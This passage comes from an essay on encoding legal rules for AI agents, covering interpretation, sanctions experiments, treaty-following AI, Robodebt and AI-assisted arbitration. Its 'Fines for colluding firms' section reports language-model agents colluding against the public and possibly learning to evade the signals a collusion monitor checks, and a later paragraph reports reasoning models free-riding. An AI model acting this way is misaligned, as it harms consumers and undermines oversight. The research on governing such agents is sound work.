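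A shared canon can also help agents coordinate, but less reliably. Two agents that both apply *ejusdem generis* will still clash if one groups cars and motorcycles as machines that people ride and the other as machines with motors. Agents therefore also need to share the judgements they make when applying the canon. A ruling on delivery robots, or a shared encoding that includes or omits line `c4`, leaves less room for such disagreement.

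### When every agent makes the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 delivery robots use the park, each from a different maker, and each maker has a 10 per cent chance of misreading the bylaw. About 100 robots will break the law. If all the makers install one shared encoding with the same 10 per cent chance of error, the expected number is still 100, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all 1,000 robots break the law, at a cost of 50,000 dollars if each makes one trip.

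A shared mistake is also harder to discover. When readings differ, some robots get stuck at the gate and their owners complain. If the gate agent and the robots have the same faulty encoding, the robots don't get stuck, both agents collect their 4 points, and the first sign of trouble may be an injured child. The payoff table leaves out everyone else in the park, so it can't show whether coordination is good for them.

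### Experiments with public rules and sanctions

*Altared Environments* (Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) tested a public rule on 16 agents trained by reinforcement learning, which were far simpler than language models. The agents planted and ate berries of three colours. Half preferred red and half green, but berries ripened fastest when one colour dominated. Agents got no reward for planting, so each had a reason to leave it to others. Agents could also "zap" one another, which took 10 points from the target.

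In one version, zapping had no further consequences. In another, a hidden rule favoured red, so an agent gained 10 points for zapping another that hadn't planted red and lost 10 for zapping one that had. The third version kept the same rewards and added a public "altar" in the middle of the map that displayed the approved colour.

With no rule, the agents never settled on a colour. With either the hidden rule or the altar, one colour came to cover more than 95 per cent of the crop. The altar group got the most reward from eating berries, after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. It also kept punishing agents that stopped planting, whereas the hidden-rule group largely gave up punishing. Since both groups were rewarded in the same way, publishing the rule seems to have made the difference. But the experimenters rewarded the agents for punishing correctly, while the buyers in Hadfield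 and Weingast's model need their own reason to punish. *Altared Environments* so tests the value of a public rule, but leaves open whether agents would enforce it without that reward.

Language models struggle when a community doesn't publish its rules. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) added a newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, to a group of two GPT-5-nano agents answering difficult exam questions. The group followed one of 48 arbitrary norms, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the norm, the other agents answered only "No response." and it lost the benefit of their reasoning.

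A newcomer that could only look back at the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet. Extra software for inferring norms helped considerably, but the newcomer then also copied irrelevant habits of individual members. When the researchers capped answers at 200 words and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, the newcomer did not become more selective about what it copied. With the best model for inferring norms, both its accuracy and its norm-following fell by more than half.

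This is a good argument for publishing the rules agents are supposed to follow. However, Wynn and colleagues left out a condition with a stated rule because it would have tested only whether models follow instructions. Gillian Hadfield co-wrote both this study and *Altared Environments*, so neither is an independent test of the theory.

### Fines for colluding firms

Agents can also coordinate against the public. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied this in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two language-model agents ran competing firms that could each make two products. Earlier research had found that such agents tend to divide the market without being told to, each specialising in a different product.

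The study compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each. In one, the firms simply maximised profit. In another, their prompts contained a written ban on collusion. The third added a public "governance graph", a file that listed each firm's possible legal states and what moved it between them:

`Active → Warning → Fined → Suspended`

One program used fixed thresholds to check the market for signs of collusion, and another applied the listed penalty. Fines started at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rose to 100 per cent, with a minimum of 200 dollars. Firms could return to good standing by competing again. In every round, both firms saw a notice about their status, the penalties and how to recover.

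| | No rules | Written ban | Public graph with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban barely helped, and with two GPT-5 Mini firms, average collusion rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The graph reduced collusion in all six combinations of models by punishing firms often. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it acted in 81 of the 90 runs. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, by contrast, the threat of a boycott is enough to keep the seller from ever cheating.

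The result supports sanctions more clearly than public rules. No group of firms faced the same fines without the notices, or the notices without the fines, so the study can't separate the two effects. The collusion score also uses the same kinds of measure that triggered the fines, namely how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market was. Firms may partly have learned to avoid those signals, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. Total profit fell by only 16 per cent, and the fines may account for some of that.

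The firms also didn't have to interpret the rule to "choose quantities independently", because the thresholds fixed what it meant for both of them. The study therefore shows how agents behave under one official reading, but it doesn't show how they handle conflicting readings.

Pairs of agents running the same model colluded no more than pairs running different models (without rules, their scores averaged about 3.0 and 3.2, respectively). Buying agents from different companies may therefore not prevent harmful coordination.

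Results like these also depend on the model. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a public goods game, in which everyone benefits from contributions to a common pot but each player gains by holding back. Agents could choose between institutions that enforced norms differently, and reasoning models tended to free-ride. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) warns that the payoffs set by the experimenter largely determine the outcomes of such experiments. That warning is fair, but payoffs can't be the whole explanation, because in one study the paper describes, cooperation rose over ten generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents.

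### Agents that follow a treaty

States have no common police force, so they resemble the buyers in the model more than the firms in the Cournot market. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose that states deploy agents that follow their instructions unless that would breach a designated treaty. Two rival states could then agree, for example, that their agents will not attack each other's critical infrastructure. At present, verifying such a promise would require intrusive inspections that might reveal secrets, and either state's agents could look for loopholes.

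The proposal adapts law-following AI but doesn't give agents legal duties of their own. The treaty limits what the agents will do, and Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that the agents' actions should legally count as actions of the state that deployed them.

Agents could interpret a treaty in two ways. They could use the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which most states already accept. Article 31 requires interpreters to give words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and article 32 lets them consult other material, such as records of the negotiations. Alternatively, the treaty could include its own rules of interpretation and set up a body to decide disputes.

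Agents that share the Vienna rules can still reach different answers. The rules combine ordinary meaning and purpose without ranking them, and for the delivery robot those two canons can support opposite conclusions. Miles argues in *Implied Terms in Treaties* that the rules even allow interpreters, in exceptional cases, to find terms that the text doesn't state. Two states could therefore each verify that the other's agents follow the treaty, and later discover that the agents interpret it differently.

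The Vienna rules also offer a way to correct this. Gardiner (2015) explains in *Interpretative Agreements and Practice* that interpreters take account of agreements between the parties about what a treaty means, and of consistent practice that shows such an agreement. States could use these agreements to settle questions that their agents flag. But if an agent's acts count as its state's practice, thousands of agents with the same mistaken reading might gradually produce evidence that the reading is correct. A treaty for AI agents should probably specify whether their routine conduct counts as state practice.

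### Terms that travel with a payment

A more basic problem for commercial agents is proving what they agreed to. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (24 June 2026) presents an open standard for this. The association, which administers arbitrations, runs the protocol with the company Integra Ledger. Founding contributors include Google and IBM.

Suppose that the delivery agent buys a day pass from the gate agent. The protocol works like this:

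1. The delivery agent retrieves the terms for this purchase, which can include the governing law and how the parties will settle disputes.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the terms, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and checks it against the one quoted for the purchase.
3. If the two match and the terms are acceptable, it pays. The fingerprint goes on record with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.
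4. In a later dispute, either side can recalculate the fingerprint from its copy and show which terms applied.

The protocol doesn't standardise the terms, block bad deals or make an agreement enforceable. If the pass excludes "vehicles", the fingerprint proves that both agents accepted that word, but not that they understood it the same way. They can, however, share a named law and a named procedure for deciding what the word means. The association has an obvious interest in promoting such procedures, but the idea doesn't depend on using its arbitrators.

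### One interpretation, or one way to settle disputes?

The protocol assumes that agents can do business without agreeing on what every term means. Hadfield and Weingast (2010), in an earlier version of their paper, seem to require more agreement. They find that law's ability to coordinate enforcement depends on "unambiguous classification". If A and B read a rule differently, A may keep buying after B has declared a boycott. B then can't tell whether A has given up on the institution or just interpreted the rule differently.

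The 2012 version partly accepts the weaker requirement, allowing the rules to support several answers if a recognised process picks one. But the model's institution announces its answer before the buyers decide whether to boycott, so the model doesn't cover later rulings. Hadfield and Weingast expect that coordination could survive some ambiguity, within limits that may be "sharp", but they haven't proved it.

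In the park, timing is the main problem. An arbitrator who rules next month can order compensation for a cold lunch but can't open the gate at noon. Expecting a ruling helps the agents at noon only if they both predict the same one, and they may not if the question is unsettled.

Even if the agents disagree about the bylaw, they could coordinate by agreeing on whose reading applies in the meantime. Suppose both know that the gate agent's reading stands until the keeper or a court overrules it, and the gate agent announces its reading before the robot leaves. If it announces "narrow", the delivery agent gets 4 by sending the robot to the gate and 2 by going around. If it announces "broad", the delivery agent gets 0 by trying the gate and 2 by going around. Either way, the delivery agent does best by following the announcement, and it can still file a claim if it thinks the reading is wrong.

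This arrangement makes the reply convincing for most purchases and deliveries, where agents can message each other first and compensate for mistakes with money. It is less convincing when there is no time to ask and the harm is permanent. For example, before two driverless cars reach a junction, they need to have the same reading of the rule on who must give way.

Where the weaker requirement is enough, it also offers some protection against shared mistakes. A delivery company that has lost money by following a reading it rejects has a reason to challenge that reading, and can point to a specific refusal at the gate. If every agent had used the same encoding from the start, nobody would have challenged the reading.

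## Who has the authority to settle what an encoded rule means?

If the delivery agent accepts the gate agent's reading until the keeper or a court overrules it, the delivery agent may be following a reading that its maker considers wrong. Lawyers are used to this, since a ruling can bind people even when it is incorrect, and being correct is not enough to make it binding.

Both possibilities came up in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care provider claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority, and an arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider had missed a 90-day deadline in the governing agreement. The provider asked the court to annul the decision, arguing that the law gives claimants three years and doesn't allow agreements to change that period. Justice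 Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. A Quebec court may not review whether an arbitrator interpreted the law correctly, and even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" decision stands unless its result offends public policy. The province's Court of Appeal had already accepted similar notice deadlines, so the arbitrator may well have been right.

Sheehan annulled the award anyway. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, he found that the arbitrator had relied on cases and legal writings that AI had invented, and had in effect delegated part of the decision. The two sides had agreed to a decision by a person chosen from a list of ten. They didn't get that decision, so the award was invalid whether or not its answer was correct.

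### Why follow a ruling you disagree with?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He imagines two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should decide based on the reasons that already apply to them, such as what they promised each other. The ruling then replaces those reasons, so a party who still weighs it against them has misunderstood the purpose of arbitration.

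Raz's usual test for this kind of authority, which he calls the normal justification thesis, is whether people would do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, if they followed the authority instead of judging for themselves. Suppose a delivery company reads park bylaws correctly 70 per cent of the time and a published program does so 90 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the company makes 300 mistakes on its own and 100 if it always follows the program. If it follows the program only when it agrees, it still makes 300 mistakes, so it benefits only by following answers it thinks are wrong.

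Some mistakes, however, are obvious. If exactly one number in a long column has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can tell the total is wrong without adding up the column again. Raz leaves open whether an authority's decision can be binding when it is clearly mistaken in this way.

The test doesn't require the authority to be human, so a sufficiently accurate program might pass it for some questions. But Raz adds in *Authority, Law, and Morality* (1985) that a directive must at least be presented as somebody's view of how people ought to behave. A program's output doesn't meet this condition by itself, though it could if the park keeper adopted it as their own ruling.

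The philosopher Stephen Darwall makes the more basic objection that a financial expert doesn't gain a right to command you just because you would do better by obeying them than by choosing your own investments. This seems correct, at least for law. The delivery company has good reason to consult an accurate program, but the council still has to give the program, or the person behind it, the power to rule.

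### The right to argue back

Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, puts more weight on how an institution reaches its decision. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), he complains that theorists concentrate on clear, stable rules and neglect hearings. He thinks people facing a penalty should be able to present evidence, argue about what the rule means, and get reasons that address their argument. On this view, a ruling computed without a hearing is defective even if it is right.

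A post in *LSPR's Blog Symposium on "Rules as Code"* (Law School Policy Review, 2025) summarises a related argument by Waldron that laws asking people to use their own judgement respect them as moral agents and cope with cases lawmakers can't foresee. "At once" in clause 2 of the park bylaw asks for this kind of judgement, because a driver has to consider how quickly it is safe to turn around. An encoding that replaces the phrase with a ten-minute limit is easier to obey, but it no longer asks the driver to make that judgement.

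Waldron's view suggests a practical way to test a machine ruling, by asking whether a good new argument about the law could change the result. With a fixed encoding, it could not. The robot's owner can correct the facts, but the program cannot consider an argument that "vehicle" means something else. A language model can consider such an argument, but earlier experiments found that models also respond to irrelevant changes of wording. In both cases, the owner needs somebody who can hear the argument and has the power to change the result.

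### Must an independent court have the last word?

COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law led by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, argues in its *Conclusions* that a norm nobody can contest in court is not a legal norm but "discipline, management or administration". On this view, legal certainty includes both the chance to contest what a norm means and a final interpretation by an independent court.

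COHUBICOL argues that readers need courts to settle what statutes mean because of how print works. Printed statutes travel far from the lawmakers who wrote them, and lawmakers can't control how distant readers understand the words. Readers therefore have to interpret the text, and they disagree. On this view, the protection courts offer came with printed text and shouldn't be assumed to survive a move to code, which runs whether or not anyone has interpreted it.

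COHUBICOL also holds that people create legal effects by speaking and writing with the right powers, as when a parliament enacts a statute or a judge gives judgment. Logic alone can't create these effects. In the park encoding, the line `O pay_50` is a claim about what the driver owes. On COHUBICOL's account, the claim becomes a binding decision only when someone with the power to decide adopts it.

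The argument for treating an official encoding as final is that it makes outcomes predictable. A delivery company could run the published encoding before a trip and get an answer in a second, while a court might take two years. Two companies with identical robots would get the same answer, whoever was on duty at the gate. The OECD (2022), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, promotes machine-readable rules partly because they could make public services faster and more consistent. A right to go to court over 50 dollars is also worth little to most people, since a lawyer would cost many times that.

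This argument is strong for small, routine charges, but it mainly supports publishing the machine's answer and letting people rely on it, which doesn't require making the answer final. Under Australian tax law, for example, a taxpayer can ask the tax office for a private ruling on how the law applies to a planned transaction. If the taxpayer relies on the ruling, the office must honour it, even if the office later decides that more tax was due. A taxpayer who disagrees with the ruling can object and go to court.

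The park council could do the same with its encoding. If the encoding let robots in and a court later held that they are vehicles, companies that had relied on the encoding would not owe 50 dollars for past trips. If the encoding kept robots out, a company could still ask a court to rule it too strict. Companies would get most of the certainty they want, and courts would still decide what the bylaw means.

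### What status should official code have?

A legislature could go further and enact the encoding itself. *Legislation as Code* (2021), by Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes of New Zealand's Brainbox Institute, advises against it. According to *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021), a summary by the New Zealand Law Foundation, which funded the research, they argue that enacting code would undermine the separation of powers, weaken the role of the judiciary and give the executive too much power.

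If the council enacted the park bylaw as a program that omits `c4`, the line that classifies robots as vehicles, for example, a judge asked about "other vehicle" would have little left to interpret, because running the program would settle the matter. Practical power would then pass to whoever maintains the program, normally officials or their contractors, because they could change the law by updating one line.

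Barraclough and his co-authors support encodings that remain subordinate to the written law. They point out that New Zealand statutes already let agencies make decisions with "automated electronic systems", and they want Parliament to give more guidance on how to assess whether such a system is reliable. They think that assessment should include whether the system interprets the law properly.

COHUBICOL warns of a threat to equality if a government drafts its rules in code and generates an English version for the public. Officials would apply one version while the public read another, and people who could read the code would know more about how the government would treat them. A milder form of this could arise even where the statute remains the law. Dutch tax statutes are still the law, but the tax authority runs its calculations on rules written in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch.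 These rules serve as its single "source of truth" and have only one possible interpretation. Most taxpayers will encounter the authority's version.

Governments have so far mostly followed the New Zealand advice. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office reports that only a minority of coded legislation's supporters want code to be the official source of law. *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026) describes the office's own approach, in which the coded version ranks below the English text and the courts decide what the text means. The office compares the code to the explanatory notes it already publishes, which courts can sometimes consider as evidence.

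It proposes three layers of code. For a law requiring banks to screen customers for money laundering, the drafting office would publish the bare logical structure of the text. The regulator would add its view of what the text requires, and a software firm would add the assumptions and procedures of a particular bank. Each layer is more useful than the one below but carries a greater risk that a court will disagree with it. The layers separate what the legislature enacted from what others added, which the encodings in earlier examples often mixed together.

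Jersey's drafters are wary of letting software make public decisions automatically. They would rather use it to direct officials to the questions that a human has to answer. Other governments are still working out their policies. The OECD's *Consultation on the Digital Provision of Law* (2026) seeks a shared framework because authorities and vendors now repeatedly translate the same laws separately. It argues that governments could lose control of the legal logic in their own systems as AI takes on more of the state's work.

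### Robodebt

An encoding doesn't need formal legal status to affect people as if it were law. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. The law calculated benefits from what people earned in each fortnight. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and, where it had no better information, spread it evenly over the year:

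```
the law:    income in a fortnight = earnings in that fortnight
Robodebt:   income in a fortnight = annual earnings / 26
```

Invented figures show what this did. A woman works for 13 fortnights at 1,000 dollars each, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, earning nothing. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 dollars a fortnight. She reported her income correctly and owes nothing. Averaging gives her an income of 500 dollars in every fortnight:

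```
average income                    13,000 / 26        = 500
supposed overpayment a fortnight  0.5 × (500 − 100)  = 200
supposed debt                     13 × 200           = 2,600
```

The department asked people to explain the discrepancy, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, it used the average and demanded the money. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at about 1.76 billion Australian dollars, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them, or just under 2,000 dollars each on average.

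A royal commission reported in 2023 that the social services department's lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. In early 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, began setting aside debts for the same reason. The government neither appealed nor changed the rule. Each of Carney's decisions covered one person, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had no easy way to learn about them.

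Legal aid lawyers then brought test cases in the Federal Court. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero before the court could rule. The second concerned about $2,750 that the department had claimed from Deanna Amato. In November 2019, the government conceded that her debt was invalid and announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. It promised refunds in May 2020, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation.

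The legislation was clear on the point that mattered, but the software applied the same wrong rule every time. People could appeal, and some won, but their appeals corrected only individual debts. The rule stayed in place because nothing obliged the department to apply a tribunal's reasoning to later letters.

### A letter that nobody had decided to send

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer wanted to rely on a computer-generated letter. He owed tax and interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official entered some details into a system that generated letters from templates, and the letter went out without the official reading it. It stated that the office would accept about 839,000 Australian dollars, including interest, by the end of January 2015. The taxpayer paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest and said it had never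 decided to waive any.

The Federal Court agreed with the tax office, two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had not concluded that the interest should be waived, so the letter was not a decision. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that technology had changed how agencies decide things and that the legal idea of a decision had to change with it. In his view, an agency should not be able to disown what looks like a decision by pointing to what an official privately thought.

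The majority's test has some merit, because an agency shouldn't have to give up public money, whatever the amount, over a faulty template, and Raz also requires a directive to be somebody's view. But the person who receives the letter can't know what went on in an official's mind. The test also works badly when an agency removes the official. If a fully automated ruling is not a decision, it may bind nobody, and a court that can review only "decisions" may be unable to review it.

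Some statutes, including Australian social security law, avoid this problem by treating the output of an approved program as the decision of the official responsible for it. Such a provision settles who made the decision, which lets people appeal, but it doesn't require anyone to check the answer. For the robot at the park gate, the council would need to decide in advance whether it is bound when the gate agent tells the delivery agent that the robot may enter. If it isn't bound, the company should know that.

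### Who signs an AI arbitrator's award?

Arbitration is the easiest place to give a machine a role in binding rulings, because the parties can consent to it. The American Arbitration Association, which also runs the protocol for recording contract terms, launched its "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025. It handles only construction disputes between two parties, with no live witnesses (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

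Despite the name, a human arbitrator signs the award. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both sides have to agree to the process, and it works like this:

1. Each side submits its arguments and evidence, then checks and comments on the AI's summaries.
2. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's list.
3. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons.
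4. The human can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, then signs it. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

Either side can then ask a court to enter judgment on the award. The two sides can also agree at the start that the award will only be advisory.

The American Arbitration Association promises that a human always decides the outcome. Its rules give the arbitrator that power but don't require a record of what the arbitrator changed in the AI's draft. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the draft award or the AI's analysis of the key issues, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator reconsidered the case or signed the draft after a quick read. The association says the process saves at least 35 per cent of the cost and 20 to 25 per cent of the time, but a figure for how often arbitrators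 overturn the AI's proposed result would be more useful for judging who decides.

In the Quebec judgment, Sheehan quoted an earlier remark by the Court of Appeal that judges often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it. An arbitrator who starts from a finished draft skips that step. But the Quebec Superior Court allows help from clerks and research assistants if the decision-maker remains responsible for the drafting, and the Wolters Kluwer analysis doesn't treat the judgment as a ban on AI.

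An award under the association's rules would probably survive the challenge that succeeded in Quebec. That challenge depended on a departure from the procedure the parties had agreed to, whereas parties who choose the AI Arbitrator agree that it will make a preliminary decision for a human to review. Their consent resolves the objection about delegation, but it doesn't make the human's review more careful.

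### What a binding ruling needs

These cases suggest what a machine-assisted ruling needs if it is to bind people and still leave the law open. The council could require a record like this one whenever the keeper uses software to decide whether a robot owes the fee:

```
case:        delivery robot 7, entered Monday at noon
ruling:      50 dollars due
reasons:     the robot moves on land, so it is a vehicle in
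             everyday speech; ordinary meaning comes first
rejected:    "other vehicle" covers only machines people ride
decided by:  the park keeper
covers:      this trip only
appeal to:   the council's review panel, within 28 days
depends on:  om > eg
```

The reasons let the owner see what to dispute. A woman whose Robodebt letter gave only a total couldn't spot the error, but she would have spotted it at once if the letter had listed earnings of 500 dollars for a fortnight when she was out of work. The rejected reading gives the review panel an alternative and shows the next keeper that the point is arguable. LegalRuleML can already store alternative readings of a passage, so recording the rejected one needs no new technology.

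The entry for the keeper gives the ruling an author, as Raz requires, so the council cannot later say that nobody decided. The right of appeal meets the demand that Waldron and COHUBICOL share. The last line of the record makes it possible to correct other cases if the ranking turns out to be wrong.

No system described here has all of these features:

| What the ruling needs | AAA's AI Arbitrator | Jersey's coded legislation | Robodebt |
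|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Brief reasons in the award | A map of the conditions, but no argument for reading them that way | A sum of money, with the averaging poorly explained |
| The rejected reading | Not required | Not part of the basic layer | No |
| Appeal | Clerical and calculation errors only, though courts can annul an award on narrow grounds | Courts decide what the law means | Yes, but each success covered one person |
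| Somebody who answers for it | The arbitrator who signs | The publisher of each layer | The department |
| A rule for updating | None in the arbitration rules | Publishers accept the risk that a court will disagree | None |

The system in the first column can bind people, which Jersey's code doesn't try to do. An award also doesn't settle the law, because an arbitrator in a later dispute about the same contract wording can decide the other way. But the association keeps awards confidential, so the public can't learn from them or criticise them. The arbitrator who signs an award is only partly accountable for it, since the rules protect arbitrators from being sued or having to testify. Judges have similar protection, but they usually publish their reasons and a higher court can correct their reading of the law.

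Updating is the weakest row of the table. Suppose a court disagrees with the keeper and holds that "other vehicle" covers only machines that people ride. In the encoding, the canon about lists (`eg`) must then prevail over ordinary meaning (`om`) for this phrase. Defeasible logic doesn't allow circular rankings, so the maintainer can't just add `eg > om`. Somebody has to remove `om > eg` or restrict it to other phrases. The court's ruling also normally settles what the bylaw meant all along, so the council has to find every ruling that depended on the old ranking and consider refunds.

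Rulings by lower bodies need different treatment. One tribunal member may be wrong, and shouldn't be able to rewrite an encoding that a whole country uses. A sensible rule would suspend the disputed line for similar cases, refer those cases to a human, and give the agency a fixed time to appeal or comply. Under such a rule, Carney's first decision would have stopped the averaging in 2017, more than two years before the government did, unless the department had been willing to defend the averaging in public.
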